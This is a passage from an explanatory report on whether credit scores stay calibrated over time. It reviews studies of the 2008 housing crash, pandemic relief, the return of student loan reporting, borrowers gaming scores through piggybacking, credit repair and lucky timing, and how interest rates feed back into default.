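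Albanesi and Vamossy provide an independent check over part of the same period. They used quarterly Experian records for a million households and a widely used credit score that they do not name. The score's Gini coefficient stayed above 0.7 from 2006 to early 2011, then fell to about 0.69 and slowly recovered to 0.72. The equivalent AUC fell to about 0.845 and recovered to 0.86. The housing crash and the worst recession in decades therefore made the score only slightly worse at ranking borrowers by risk, and only after a delay, which broadly supports FICO's account.

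Their main finding, though, is that a rival model they built predicted default more accurately than the credit score. It combined a neural network with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It used 79 items from the same credit reports and predicted the same outcome, falling 90 days behind on any debt within two years. They trained it on data from one calendar quarter and tested it on the quarter two years later. For example, the forecasts for mid-2008 came from a model trained on data from mid-2006. The rival put about 91% of random pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter in the right order (an average AUC of 0.91), compared with 85% for the credit score.

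Albanesi and Vamossy then sorted borrowers into the industry's five risk categories, once by score and once by their model, keeping each category the same size under both methods. The two methods put 41 percent of people in different categories. Among people with near-prime scores, from 601 to 660, the figure was about 70 percent. This is partly because the near-prime category is narrow and has neighbors on both sides, so a modest change in rank can move someone out of it. But the differences matter, because a lender looking only at the score would have treated people with different default rates alike. Of the people with subprime scores, the model also placed slightly more than half in subprime, and 48 percent of them later defaulted. It placed another 22 percent in near prime, and only 17 percent of them defaulted.

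A score's ranking accuracy can therefore stay steady for a decade while remaining well below what its own inputs allow. This is only partly comparable to a model that is stable but not optimal, because lenders never used the rival model to decide who got a loan. Albanesi and Vamossy tested it on people whose loans and interest rates depended on the existing score, and they say lending conditions would presumably change if lenders switched. Score makers also accept limits that the researchers did not impose directly, such as a rule that a worse record must never earn a higher score.

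### Subprime mortgages

Bhardwaj and Sengupta studied subprime mortgages, the part of the market where one would most expect a score to fail. Their data covered more than seven million loans from 2000 to 2006, when lenders made the loans that later set off the financial crisis. They placed borrowers in groups spanning 40 points of credit score and measured how many more people in each group went two years without falling 90 days behind than in the group just below. They compared loans from the same year, so both groups faced the same national economy. They repeated the comparison with controls for the size of the loan relative to the house's value, proof of income, local house prices, unemployment and other features.

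The table below shows their figures for two low-scoring groups, 540–579 and 580–619. The last row is the ratio of the monthly default rates that their estimates imply, with the controls in place.

| Year of the loan | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the higher group, raw (percentage points) | 4.45 | 3.57 | 3.88 | 1.68 |
| Advantage with controls (percentage points) | 1.87 | 2.96 | 3.63 | 5.28 |
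| Default rate of the higher group ÷ that of the lower | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

In the raw figures, the gap in default rates between borrowers forty points apart had shrunk considerably by 2006. With the controls, it nearly tripled. That rise exaggerates the improvement, because a gap in percentage points tends to widen whenever defaults rise across the board, as it did in the invented lender's second year. The ratio in the last row is less sensitive to this. It fell until 2004 and then rose partway back, so the score's ranking of borrowers seems to have held up rather than kept improving.

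The raw advantage of higher scores shrank because lenders increasingly let them make up for other risks. In 2000, each extra percentage point of borrowing against the house's value went with a score 0.3 points higher, and by 2005 it went with a score 0.9 points higher. In 2006, someone at 600 was a better risk than someone at 570 with the same loan, but the person at 600 was likely to have a bigger loan or less proof of income. In the raw 2006 figures, people at 580–599 did slightly worse than people at 560–579, but with controls they did better by 1.8 points.

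The two results matter to different parties. Fair Isaac could reasonably say that its ranking had held, but investors who owned the mortgages faced the raw result, because they couldn't buy a loan with its other features held constant. The mortgage default models that investors used in those years failed partly for related reasons, which had to do with lenders checking borrowers less.

Bhardwaj and Sengupta also looked for score inflation. Between 2000–2002 and 2004–2006, the share of people scoring above about 600 rose by 11.6 percentage points among subprime borrowers and by 0.5 points in the general population. So the rise in subprime scores came from a change in who got these loans rather than a general rise in scores. They found no sign of large-scale score manipulation by borrowers, though they add that only widespread manipulation would have shown up among so many loans.

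House prices had a far larger effect on calibration. Bhardwaj and Sengupta studied loans with a low introductory rate for two years. Where prices had grown more than 8 percent, the lowest-scoring quarter of borrowers defaulted at 4.9 times the rate of the highest-scoring quarter, which served as the baseline. Where prices had grown by 1 percent or less, or had fallen, the highest-scoring quarter defaulted at 18.8 times that baseline rate and the lowest-scoring quarter at 56.3 times. Borrowers with high scores in flat or falling markets were nearly four times as likely to default as those with low scores in booming markets, although higher scores meant fewer defaults in both.

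### Pandemic relief

Economic shocks and adaptation to the score can both change the default rate at a given score, but their effects should follow different patterns. A shock starts at a particular time, affects people whether or not they have looked at their scores, and fades when its cause does. Adaptation should grow as people learn how the score works, be concentrated near cutoffs and in the inputs that borrowers or lenders control, and persist.

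The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusual shock because it changed credit records as well as the economy. Governments sent households money, and lenders allowed borrowers to skip payments without reporting them as late. According to the Federal Reserve (2021), the relief rules probably made recent payment history a less reliable sign of risk. The share of people with scores below 620 fell from about 23 percent to 18 percent.

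By the third quarter of 2023, people with scores below 620 were at least 30 days late on 15.2 percent of their car debt, up from about 12 percent at the end of 2019. In *The Effects of Credit Score Migration*, Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues (2024) examined how much of this rise came from people moving between score groups. They recalculated the rates using each borrower's score from late 2019. Delinquency in the low group was then 10.4 percent instead of 15.2 on car loans, and 9.5 percent instead of 15.4 on credit cards. The rate for all borrowers together was 3.5 percent either way.

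Suppose 100 people have low scores and 12 of them will fall behind. Relief lifts 25 of the 100 over 620, and only one of those 25 will fall behind. That leaves 11 among the remaining 75, so the rate rises from 12 to 14.7 percent though nobody has behaved any differently. Driscoll and colleagues caution that the recalculated figure is not the "true" rate. It probably also overstates the effect, because a score from 2019 predicts behavior in 2023 less well than one from 2022, and older scores separate groups less clearly even in ordinary times.

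People whose scores had recently risen were less likely to default than people still at their old scores, but more likely to than people already at their new ones. Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion study* reports the credit bureau's comparison of people who took out loans in the third quarter of 2021 with borrowers before the pandemic. Those whose scores had recently risen repaid credit cards and personal loans like earlier borrowers with scores 25 points lower, and car loans like those with scores 10 points lower. On the illustrative points scale from earlier, a drop from 620 to 595 raises the default rate from about 11 percent to about 16 percent.

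When only some scores are inflated, the problem is worse than an ordinary loss of calibration, because the score can rank borrowers in the wrong order. If every borrower at 620 becomes riskier by the same amount, a lender can raise its cutoff. But if some borrowers at 620 are as risky as a typical 595, they are worse risks than a borrower whose 610 is accurate, even though they score higher. TransUnion, which sells scores, maintained that scores still ranked risk extremely well, and over the whole range they probably did.

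FICO later gave its own account of what bond investors had begun calling "FICO drift". At a given score, the number of people who repaid for each one who defaulted peaked in the first years of the pandemic, then moved back toward its earlier level as relief ended. Meanwhile, the gap in repayment between high and low scores stayed wide. A temporary shock would produce a rise and fall on that schedule.

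More recent figures show no single trend. FICO (2026) took people's scores in October 2024 and followed their existing accounts for a year. Compared with the year before, serious delinquency on credit cards fell in every score band. On car loans it was flat or lower for people below 620 but higher for those above. On mortgages it rose at all scores below 700, most of all below 580. FICO used a different version of its score for each kind of loan, so the bands aren't quite comparable. If borrowers had only become better at raising their scores, repayment at a given score would probably have worsened on all three.

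Causes specific to each kind of loan fit the pattern better. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that higher car prices and interest rates raised monthly car payments by nearly 30 percent between 2020 and 2023. It links the earlier rise in card delinquency to growing card debt and looser lending, and its later leveling to slower borrowing and tighter standards. FICO thinks mortgage borrowers fell behind later than others because rising house prices had let them refinance or borrow against their homes.

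Lenders can also change the delinquency rate by how they handle people who are already late. The share of subprime car loans at least 60 days late hovered around 6 percent from mid-2024 to late 2025, the highest in over twenty years of data. But in *Do Recent Auto Loan Delinquency Rates Overstate Borrower Distress?*, Cheney, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which subprime borrowers first fell behind had been roughly steady for three years. The share of late loans grew because loans stayed late longer before lenders repossessed the car or wrote off the debt. Lenders may have been granting more extensions, which move missed payments to the end of the loan. A researcher who used the 6 percent to measure how many people fall behind at a given score would see a loss of calibration caused largely by how lenders handled late loans.

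### The return of student loans

For nearly five years, late payments on federal student loans did not appear on credit reports. When the payment pause began in 2020, the government marked loans that were late, but not yet in default, as current. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that the median score of people who had been late in 2019 rose from 501 to 575 in a year, largely because of this change in how their loans were recorded.

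Student loan payments came due again in late 2023, but missed payments stayed off credit reports for more than a year. By September 2024, the blog estimates, 9.7 million borrowers were behind on their student loans, and card issuers could not see this on their credit reports. When reporting resumed, the recorded delinquency rate on student loans jumped from below 1 percent to nearly 8 percent in the first quarter of 2025, as Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Student Loan Delinquencies Are Back, and Credit Scores Take a Tumble*. By FICO's count, 7.1 million people got a new late mark, and their scores fell by 62 points on average.

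Higher scores tend to fall further. In data from 2016 to 2019, a first serious student loan delinquency was associated with a drop of 87 points for people with scores below 620 and 171 points for people at 760 or above. Someone whose missed payments went unreported through 2024 could have had a score of 760 in December and about 590 in the spring, even if her finances had barely changed. Her old score was too high for her risk. The new one may be too low if she missed the bills because of a mix-up with the company collecting them, a problem several readers complained about in comments on the blog post.

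The marks therefore corrected some scores and may have made others less accurate. It's too early to say which effect is larger, because FICO's latest default rates by score start from scores in October 2024, before the marks came back. Recorded student loan delinquency has stayed high but seems to be slowing. Farrington (2026), in *New York Fed*, reports that 10.9 percent of balances were at least 90 days late in the third quarter of 2026, while the rate at which balances newly became that late had fallen from 14.26 percent to 7.72 percent.

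Nearly all of this looks like shock rather than adaptation. The scores jumped when officials changed what lenders had to report and fell when officials changed it back, without borrowers having to do anything. The two aren't entirely separate, though, because officials would have had little reason to keep late payments off credit reports if nobody used the reports to make decisions.

The clearest adaptation in these years came from lenders. Card issuers tightened their approvals in late 2022 after delinquencies rose, and FICO partly credits this for the later improvement. Tighter approvals would lower the default rate at a given score if issuers rejected applicants who looked weakest on other grounds, which would again be a change in who got the loans. The years since 2020 are therefore a poor test of the claim that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before. The default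 rate at a given score moved a great deal, but so much else was changing that borrowers and lenders could have been slowly learning to use the score without anyone being able to detect it.

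## Borrowers who raise their scores without lowering their risk

Borrowers did little to cause the swings in default rates at a given score after 2020, but they can change those rates by gaming their scores. If enough people near 620 raise their scores without becoming safer, the default rate at 620 will rise. To tell this apart from an economic shock, researchers need to know who would have reason to game a score, how much money or effort it would take, and what traces it would leave.

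### When gaming pays

The standard model comes from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, who introduce it with an example about schools. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well, so an admissions office could predict success by counting books. Parents who heard about this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the model, an institution publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting people, and each person then decides whether to change the features that the rule uses. A person whom the rule would reject changes her features only if

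c(x, x′) < 2

Here x is her current record, x′ is the lowest-cost record that the rule would accept, and c is the cost of moving from x to x′. The 2 only sets the scale, since the model counts acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, a difference of 2.

In dollars, suppose a lender accepts everyone who scores 620 or more, acceptance is worth $3,000 to each applicant, and raising a score costs $100 a point. An applicant with a score of s will game it if

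100 × (620 − s) < 3,000

Applicants who start between 591 and 619 all pay to reach 620 and stop there, because further points cost money and gain them nothing. On the illustrative points scale from earlier, people who score 620 without paying to raise their score default 11.1 percent of the time. If equal numbers of applicants start at each score, the group that ends up at 620 defaults 13.9 percent of the time, although nobody's risk has changed.

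A lender that knows all this can raise its cutoff to 649. Applicants who start at 620 or above, and only those, will then find it worth paying to get in. But an applicant who starts at 620 has to spend $2,900 to get in, even though her old score already showed she was qualified. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which the cutoff rises from 50 to 52, and calls the extra effort by qualified people the "cost of strategy."

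Hardt and colleagues assume that changing the features never changes the outcome. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews later models that drop this assumption and divide features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and proxies, which are only correlated with it. Studying harder changes a causal feature. Podimata's example of gaming is a person who takes out more credit cards without becoming more creditworthy. The features in real credit records are harder to sort, as the example of Ana's card limit showed.

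### Unequal ability to game

In the dollar example, everyone who ends up at 620 started with a higher score than anyone still below it. The lender can no longer tell the people at 620 apart, but the score never ranks a riskier borrower above a safer one. That changes if some people can raise their scores for less money than others.

Suppose half the applicants can raise their scores for $100 a point, perhaps because a loan officer advises them, and the other half must pay $500. An applicant who starts at 595 and faces the low price will go up to 620, while one who starts at 610 and faces the high price will stay there. On the points scale, the first applicant has a 16.2 percent chance of default and the second 12.9 percent, so the score ranks them in the wrong order. The problem gets worse as acceptance becomes more valuable.

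| Value of being accepted | Who games at $100 a point | Who games at $500 a point | Default rate among people at 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | Nobody | 11.1% |
| $3,000 | 591–619 | 615–619 | 13.5% |
| $10,000 | 521–619 | 601–619 | 22.1% |

The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this "muddled information," the title of their 2019 paper. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, explain how it departs from the older theory of signaling. In that theory, better candidates always find a signal easier to send, so the signal identifies them. If people also differ in their ability to game the score, and nobody can observe that ability, a high score may reflect low risk or skill at gaming. Higher stakes lead people to use their gaming ability more, so the score carries less information about risk. Lenders in Frankel and Kartik's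 model allow for this, unlike those in the example above.

Gaming doesn't always make a score less accurate. Björkegren and colleagues note that if everybody games equally well, all the scores shift together and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can even improve if the people who game easily are also lower-risk borrowers. For example, a household organized enough to learn how card use affects its score may well be organized enough to pay its bills.

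One of the three economists who wrote *Credit Score Doctors* may have raised his own score without lowering his risk. He had recently arrived in the United States with a minimal credit score, and his real estate agent told him to borrow against his old car. Three one-month loans of $5,000 raised his score by more than 140 points, to 745. The loans' only effect on his finances was to cost him interest. But he was a salaried academic whose score was low mainly because he had no American credit record, so 745 may have been a more accurate measure of his risk.

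### Home buyers who crossed into a better band

Hu and colleagues looked for gaming among first-time home buyers. They used the New York Fed's Consumer Credit Panel, a 5 percent random sample of Americans with credit records. The data come from Equifax and use its risk score instead of FICO's. Their sample was 170,624 people who bought between 2000 and 2012 and whose scores had stayed between 450 and 740 over the previous year. They sorted scores into subprime (550–619), near prime (620–679) and prime (680–739) bands, and counted a buyer as having "crossed" if her score was in a higher band than four quarters earlier.

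Among people with the same current score, crossing into a higher band raised the chance of buying in a given quarter by about 2.2 percentage points, when only about 3 percent of the panel bought in a typical quarter. A rise within a band made no difference. This is good evidence that lenders' cutoffs affect when people buy, but it isn't evidence of gaming, because someone who had paid off her debts would also buy once she reached 620.

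So Hu and colleagues checked who later fell behind. Buyers who crossed into a higher score band repaid less well than others in that band. If their scores had risen because their finances had improved, the two groups should have repaid about equally well. The table shows the share of buyers who fell at least 90 days behind, or did something comparably serious, on any account.

| Band at purchase | Within one year: stayed in band | Within one year: crossed into it | Within four years: stayed in band | Within four years: crossed into it |
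|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subprime (550–619) | 24.4% | 32.6% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| Near prime (620–679) | 7.7% | 10.7% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Prime (680–739) | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.7% | 16.3% |

The most striking gap, in the top row, involves buyers who rose into the subprime band from below 550. Those who rose above 620 are in the near-prime row, where the gap in the first year was 3 percentage points.

The raw figures also exaggerate the gap, because someone who has just entered a band is more likely to be near the bottom of it. Hu and colleagues compared buyers with the same current score and age who had bought in the same state and year. Those who had crossed into a higher band were 1.7 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind within two years, compared with raw gaps of 8.6 points in the subprime band, 5.3 in near prime and 3.0 in prime. For delinquency on the mortgage itself, which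 matters most to the mortgage lender, the adjusted gap was 0.5 points.

Hu and colleagues roughly estimate that mixing the two groups costs 0.24 to 0.38 percentage points of interest a year. On a $100,000 mortgage, that adds up to between $7,100 and $11,200 over the life of the loan. Borrowers who belong in the band help pay this cost.

### Lucky timing

Luck could produce the same results. Suppose a woman's score is usually about 600 but happens to be 622 in the quarter when she applies for a mortgage. The lender approves her, her score drifts back to 600, and she is about as likely to default as other people at 600. Someone who has scored 622 for years is a better risk, but the lender sees the same number for both, even though neither has tried to game the score. Statisticians call the drift back toward the average regression to the mean.

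Scores move enough for luck to matter a lot. The standard deviation of the four-quarter change was 45 points. In the year before they bought, a quarter of buyers gained 36 points or more and another quarter lost 14 or more. People in the panel were in a higher band than a year earlier in 23 percent of all the quarters Hu and colleagues observed, compared with 29 percent at the time of purchase. Deliberate effort can't plausibly explain most of those crossings. In the year after purchase, buyers who had crossed into the near-prime band lost points steadily, while those who had stayed in it gained a little. This doesn't show whether the earlier gains came from artificial boosts or luck, because both would wear off that way.

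Hu and colleagues tried to rule out luck by including the size of each buyer's recent score change in the comparison. They argue that if scores were only returning to their average, a larger recent rise should predict the same extra delinquency whether or not the buyer had crossed into a new band. Instead, each additional 100-point rise in score was associated with 0.9 percentage points more delinquency among buyers who had stayed in their band and 3.9 percentage points more among those who had crossed.

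This evidence is weaker than it seems. The test assumes that the effect of a lucky rise increases linearly with its size. If a rise of 80 points is more than twice as misleading as one of 40, people who crossed the cutoff would show a steeper slope even without gaming, because they had more of the large rises. In the same estimates, crossing made no difference to delinquency for a buyer whose score had changed by the average amount. This fits poorly with the gaming explanation, because gamers in the strategic classification model stop raising their scores once they reach the cutoff. The chance of buying also increased with the size of the rise, and Hu and colleagues concede that people aiming precisely for a cutoff would show the opposite pattern.

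A better test uses house prices. Buyers have more reason to hurry in cities where prices have been rising quickly, but luck with credit scores should be no more common there. Hu and colleagues compared the quarter of metropolitan areas with the fastest recent price growth to the quarter with the slowest. The delinquency gap between buyers who had crossed and buyers who hadn't was about 1.9 percentage points where prices grew fastest and 1.05 where they grew slowest. The difference between these gaps is only marginally statistically significant.

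Buyers in fast-growing areas had raised their scores in different ways from buyers in slow-growing areas. In fast-growing areas, 24 percent had reduced the number of cards they had near the limit in ways other than just paying down balances, such as getting higher limits, compared with 18 percent in slow-growing areas. Buyers in fast-growing areas were also more likely to pay off old loans while taking out new ones (7.0 percent against 3.9), and less likely to cut card use by paying down what they owed (9.8 percent against 12.7) or to pay off loans without taking out new ones (6.8 against 13.0).

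These differences fit the gaming explanation. But the four percentages add up to about 47 in both kinds of area, so buyers in hot markets seem to have chosen different methods rather than done more to raise their scores overall. People saving for a down payment on an expensive house have less cash for paying off debts, and banks may have raised card limits more readily during a boom. Either could explain the pattern even if no buyer was trying to raise a credit score.

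None of these methods had much effect, either. Each added three percentage points or less to the chance that a buyer's score rose over the year. Hu and colleagues do not report whether buyers who used the cosmetic methods later fell behind more often than buyers who paid down their debts, which would have been the most direct test.

They take no strong stand on whether buyers raised their scores or waited for a good quarter, but they think waiting was probably uncommon because most people couldn't easily monitor their scores in those years. A 2003 law gave Americans the right to free annual credit reports, and the first bank to offer its cardholders a running FICO score began in 2007. However, a borrower can benefit from lucky timing without monitoring her score, for example if a lender refuses her at 611 in March and accepts her at 624 in September.

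If borrowers were learning to game scores, the gap should have grown as scores became easier to see. The adjusted two-year gap was 1.3 percentage points for people who bought from 2000 to 2003, 2.2 for 2004 to 2007 and 1.5 for 2008 to 2011. It widened during the housing boom and then narrowed, so incentives or loose lending seem to have mattered more than learning.

### Renting a stranger's good record

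Piggybacking is a much clearer case of gaming, because it improves a person's record without changing anything else about her. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) explains how a rule meant to help married women made it possible. A cardholder can name an "authorized user," who may use the card but doesn't owe the bill. Since 1975, a Federal Reserve rule has required lenders to report such accounts for spouses and to consider them in credit decisions, because many wives had no credit history in their own names. Lenders generally report all authorized users without saying which are spouses. The account's entire history then appears on the user's record, even if she was only just added.

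Around 2007, companies began selling authorized-user status on strangers' credit cards. The customer paid $1,000 to $2,000, and the cardholder could earn about $200 a month. The customer never got the card or its number.

The fee can be worth paying. Hu and colleagues found that near-prime buyers paid about a quarter of a percentage point less interest than subprime buyers borrowing the same share of the house's value. On a $150,000, 30-year mortgage, this saves about $24 a month, enough to recover a $1,500 fee in a little over five years. The fee could pay for itself at once if the lender would otherwise refuse the applicant.

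To find out how much piggybacking could raise scores, Avery and colleagues took 232,467 real credit records from 2003 and added an imaginary account to each. The account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They chose an age and limit better than those of about nine in ten accounts. They then recalculated everyone's score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and one point equals about five FICO points.

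The average gain was 6.9 points, or about 35 on the FICO scale. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points, or more than 100 on the FICO scale. The added account moved 28 percent of subprime borrowers and 35 percent of near-prime borrowers into a higher band. It did the same for half of the subprime borrowers who had no more than two accounts of their own.

Piggybacking did far less for people with bad records. Only 8 percent of subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies in the previous two years moved up. Piggybacking therefore works best for people whose scores are based on little information, some of whom are good risks.

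Avery and colleagues intended these figures as roughly an upper bound, because a real rented account might be less impressive, or the cardholder might stop paying and drag the customer's score down. They could not tell how many people had bought places on strangers' cards, since a paying customer looks the same on a credit record as a daughter on her father's account. The rating agency Fitch had reported finding authorized-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who defaulted on their mortgages, but this doesn't prove much, because 35 percent of all people with scores had at least one such account.

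Score makers could ignore authorized-user accounts. When Avery and colleagues refitted their model without them, its K-S statistic on newly opened accounts fell only from 57.1 to 57.0, but for people with no more than two accounts of their own it fell from 42.7 to 40.2. Real family accounts are most informative for the people who have the most to gain from renting fake ones, so ignoring all authorized-user accounts would make scores less accurate for those people. Fair Isaac chose to give the accounts less weight instead.

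### Credit repair and disputes

A borrower can also try to get true bad marks taken off her record. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone can dispute an item, and the credit-reporting agency generally has 30 days to investigate. If the agency can't verify the item, it must delete it, even if the item is accurate. A credit repair company can therefore dispute everything negative on a client's record and hope that some lenders don't reply in time. These deletions are hard to study, because removing a true late payment leaves the same record as correcting a false one.

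There is clearly demand for credit repair, since Hu and colleagues found about half a million search results for "credit score repair," but it is less clear how well the service works. Congress passed the Credit Repair Organizations Act in 1996 after a public outcry over abuses in the business, and a 1990 complaint in the *Congressional Record* said that the clinics mostly took their customers' money. A customer who pays for credit repair and gets nothing has paid to game the score without changing it.

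Bankruptcies come off credit records after a set number of years, which provides some evidence about what happens when true marks disappear. Hu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Will Dobbie and others, who found that people's scores rise when this happens, and that they then open more cards and carry higher balances. To check whether this explained their own results, Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis without anyone who had ever had a bankruptcy on record. The adjusted delinquency gap was 1.8 percentage points instead of 1.7, so expiring bankruptcies weren't responsible. This check can't detect other kinds of deleted marks, though, such as a late payment that an agency removed after a dispute.

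### Paying people to fool an app

Researchers can see gaming much better if they design the score and pay people to game it, as Björkegren and colleagues did in Nairobi. Many Kenyan lenders score borrowers by how they use their phones, and about 27 percent of adults had an outstanding loan of this type at the time. Borrowers have noticed, and in a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in a digital account.

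Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so their app instead predicted people's income, performance on an intelligence test and overall phone activity. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners. In some weeks the app paid people to do more of one thing, such as sending texts or making calls, to measure how easily they could change each behavior. In other weeks it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw the classification formula, and others knew only the prize.

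Texting was the easiest behavior to change. Each extra cent paid per text led to about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent paid per person called during working hours led to calls to about half a person more. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behavior 2.5 times as easily as someone at the 10th. This is evidence from real people of the unequal ability that Frankel and Kartik's result depends on, although part of the difference comes from estimates of traits the researchers couldn't observe.

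People who didn't know the formula often changed the wrong things. The formula for high earners rewarded more calls and fewer texts, and participants who knew only the prize did the opposite. Those who saw the formula moved in the right direction, but the estimates are so noisy that the true changes could be zero.

Averaged over the three traits, an ordinary prediction formula's typical error in the payments it assigned rose from $4.00 when the formula was secret to $4.93 when participants could see it, an increase of 23 percent. Björkegren and colleagues also built a formula designed to account for gaming, which put less weight on behaviors that were easy to fake. Its error when participants could see it was $4.31, about 8 percent above that of the secret ordinary formula.

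These comparisons rest on only 216 to 252 person-weeks for each visible formula. Phone use was also a poor guide to income in the first place, explaining about 2 percent of the variation, so a lender might not have trusted it. The researchers had also coached everyone on how to change their phone habits. The experiment shows that ordinary people will game a score when they know how it works and get paid for it, but not how many American borrowers game a formula they have never seen.

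### How much gaming there could be

Hu and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit on the harm from one kind of gaming. About 29 percent of buyers had crossed into a better band, and they were 1.7 percentage points more likely to fall seriously behind within two years. If that whole difference was due to gaming and none of it to luck, gaming produced roughly one extra delinquent buyer in every 200, or about one in 700 counting only delinquency on the mortgage.

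Those numbers would be hard to detect in national data, where a change in house prices can multiply default rates several times over. They are consistent with the findings of Bhardwaj and Sengupta, who saw no sign of large-scale score manipulation among millions of subprime loans. The numbers exclude people who gamed their scores without changing bands, and buyers outside the 450–740 range. They also cover only first-time home buyers up to 2012, so they are weak evidence about credit cards, car loans, or what people do now that many can check their scores on a phone.

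Gaming is probably spread unevenly among borrowers, and the average also hides this. Somebody with a ten-year record and four late payments can do little to raise their score in a month, while somebody with one new card might be able to pay for a temporary increase of a hundred points. A lender that attracts many applicants with short records, or that works with brokers who coach their clients, could have a serious problem with gaming even if the national figures showed no sign of it.

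A lender deciding on a single application may not care much whether a recent rise came from gaming or luck, since the applicant is riskier than her score suggests either way. The cause matters more for predicting what happens next. People can get better at gaming as they learn how a score works, and they will try harder if more money depends on it. They can't get better at being lucky, but luck still has an effect because lenders' cutoffs let people buy in the quarters when their scores are unusually high.

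## Scores that change whether people repay

Gaming changes a borrower's score without changing her risk, but a score can also change the risk itself. A lender who sees a score of 615 may charge a higher rate, and the higher payment may cause the default the lender feared. A borrower who learns that her score is 615 may start paying her bills on time. And when a bad mark disappears from her record, lenders may lend her more, which leaves her with more debt to repay.

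Ordinary loan records are a poor guide to the size of these effects. Lenders charge riskier people more, so borrowers with expensive loans would default more often even if the price had no effect on anyone. A high rate also changes who borrows, because people with better offers turn it down. Economists call this adverse selection, and they use the term moral hazard for a change in behavior after someone has the loan. Default data can't easily separate moral hazard from an inability to meet a bigger payment, but both are effects of the price, and both contribute to the feedback loop. Adverse selection is different because it changes who borrows without changing how any borrower repays.

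### A surprise discount in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Observing Unobservables*, used a 2003 field experiment to separate selection from the effect of price. They worked with a South African company that made small loans without collateral, typically about $150 for four months at around 200 percent a year. The company mailed offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each offer had a randomly chosen monthly interest rate between 3.25 percent and the client's normal rate, which was 11.75 percent for most.

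About 9 percent of the clients applied, and 4,348 got a loan. The company's software then gave 41 percent of them a lower rate than the letter had offered. By then the applicants had already decided to borrow, and the loan officers had made their decisions without knowing about the discount. Clients who accepted 10 percent and paid 10 had selected themselves in the same way as clients who accepted 10 percent but paid 6, so any average difference in repayment between the two groups comes from the interest rate. Clients who accepted 10 percent but paid 6 faced the same terms as clients who accepted 6 percent and paid 6, so any average difference between those groups comes from the kind of client each offer attracted.

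After the borrowers had finished the paperwork, the company also told 47 percent of them that they could keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing. The table shows the effects on three measures of default in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| | Share of debt past due (average 9%) | Share of months in arrears (average 22%) | Loan in collection (average 12%) |
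|---|---|---|---|
| Paying one point more per month | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.6 (0.3) | +0.1 (0.5) |
| Accepting an offer one point higher per month | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.2 (0.3) | +0.7 (0.5) |
| Promise of cheap future loans | −1.9 (1.0) | −2.8 (1.1) | −2.5 (1.2) |

The price effect in the top row is small and uncertain. It is weakest for loans in collection, which typically had three or more months of missed payments and so are closest to the outcome a credit score predicts. The selection effect was about as large and just as uncertain. Simply comparing clients who borrowed at different rates would have put the effect of price on past-due debt at about one point, twice the causal estimate.

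The promise had the clearest effect, cutting default by 13 to 21 percent. It lowered the interest rate on any later loan by an average of 3.5 points a month. By the estimates in the top row, the same reduction on the current loan would cut the share of debt past due by about 1.75 points, and the promise alone cut it by 1.9. Clients responded about as much to the price of a future loan as to the price of their current one. A good credit score also mostly affects the terms of future loans, so a borrower who knows this has a reason to pay today. Scoring may therefore lower default overall even though it makes some loans more expensive.

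Everyone in the experiment had borrowed from the company before and repaid. First-time borrowers, who defaulted twice as often as repeat borrowers, might respond more strongly. The experiment also only cut rates, and a surprise increase could do more harm than an equal cut does good.

In *Liquidity Constraints and Imperfect Information in Subprime Lending*, Adams, Einav and Levin (2007) found that default rates on American car loans rise significantly with loan size, which gives lenders a reason to cap loans. The riskiest borrowers also wanted the largest loans, but pricing by risk substantially reduced that problem. Charging more for higher predicted risk makes a given loan harder to repay, but it can also help repayment by discouraging the riskiest borrowers from taking the largest loans.

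A lender could in principle allow for its own effect on repayment. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest predicting default conditional on the interest rate, so that Ana would have one predicted risk at 7 percent and a higher one at 9. But in the lender's records, the people who paid 9 percent were mostly riskier to begin with, so a formula fitted to those records would overstate the rate's effect. To measure that effect, the lender would need to vary rates at random, as the South African company did. This would be even harder for Fair Isaac, because it sells one score to many lenders and does not know what any of them will charge.

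### From monthly points to annual ones

American lenders quote interest by the year, and one point a month is twelve points a year. Dividing the South African result of 0.5 percentage points by 12 suggests that an extra annual point adds about 0.04 percentage points to the default rate.

That is probably too low. People default when they can't meet a payment, and on a four-month loan the interest rate hardly changes the payment. If a client repaid 1,000 rand in four equal installments, going from 10.75 to 11.75 percent a month would raise each installment by about 2 percent. On a $10,000 car loan over four years, going from 10 to 11 percent a *year* also raises the payment by about 2 percent. If households respond to the size of the payment, the 0.5 applies to the car loan without any division.

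The sampling error is also large. The range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from below zero to 1.1 points, both for past-due debt and for loans in collection. An extra percentage point of annual interest on an American car loan might therefore add anywhere from nothing to 1.1 points to the default rate, with a central estimate of about 0.5. That central estimate depends on an assumption about payments that the experiment did not test.

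### Looking at one's own score

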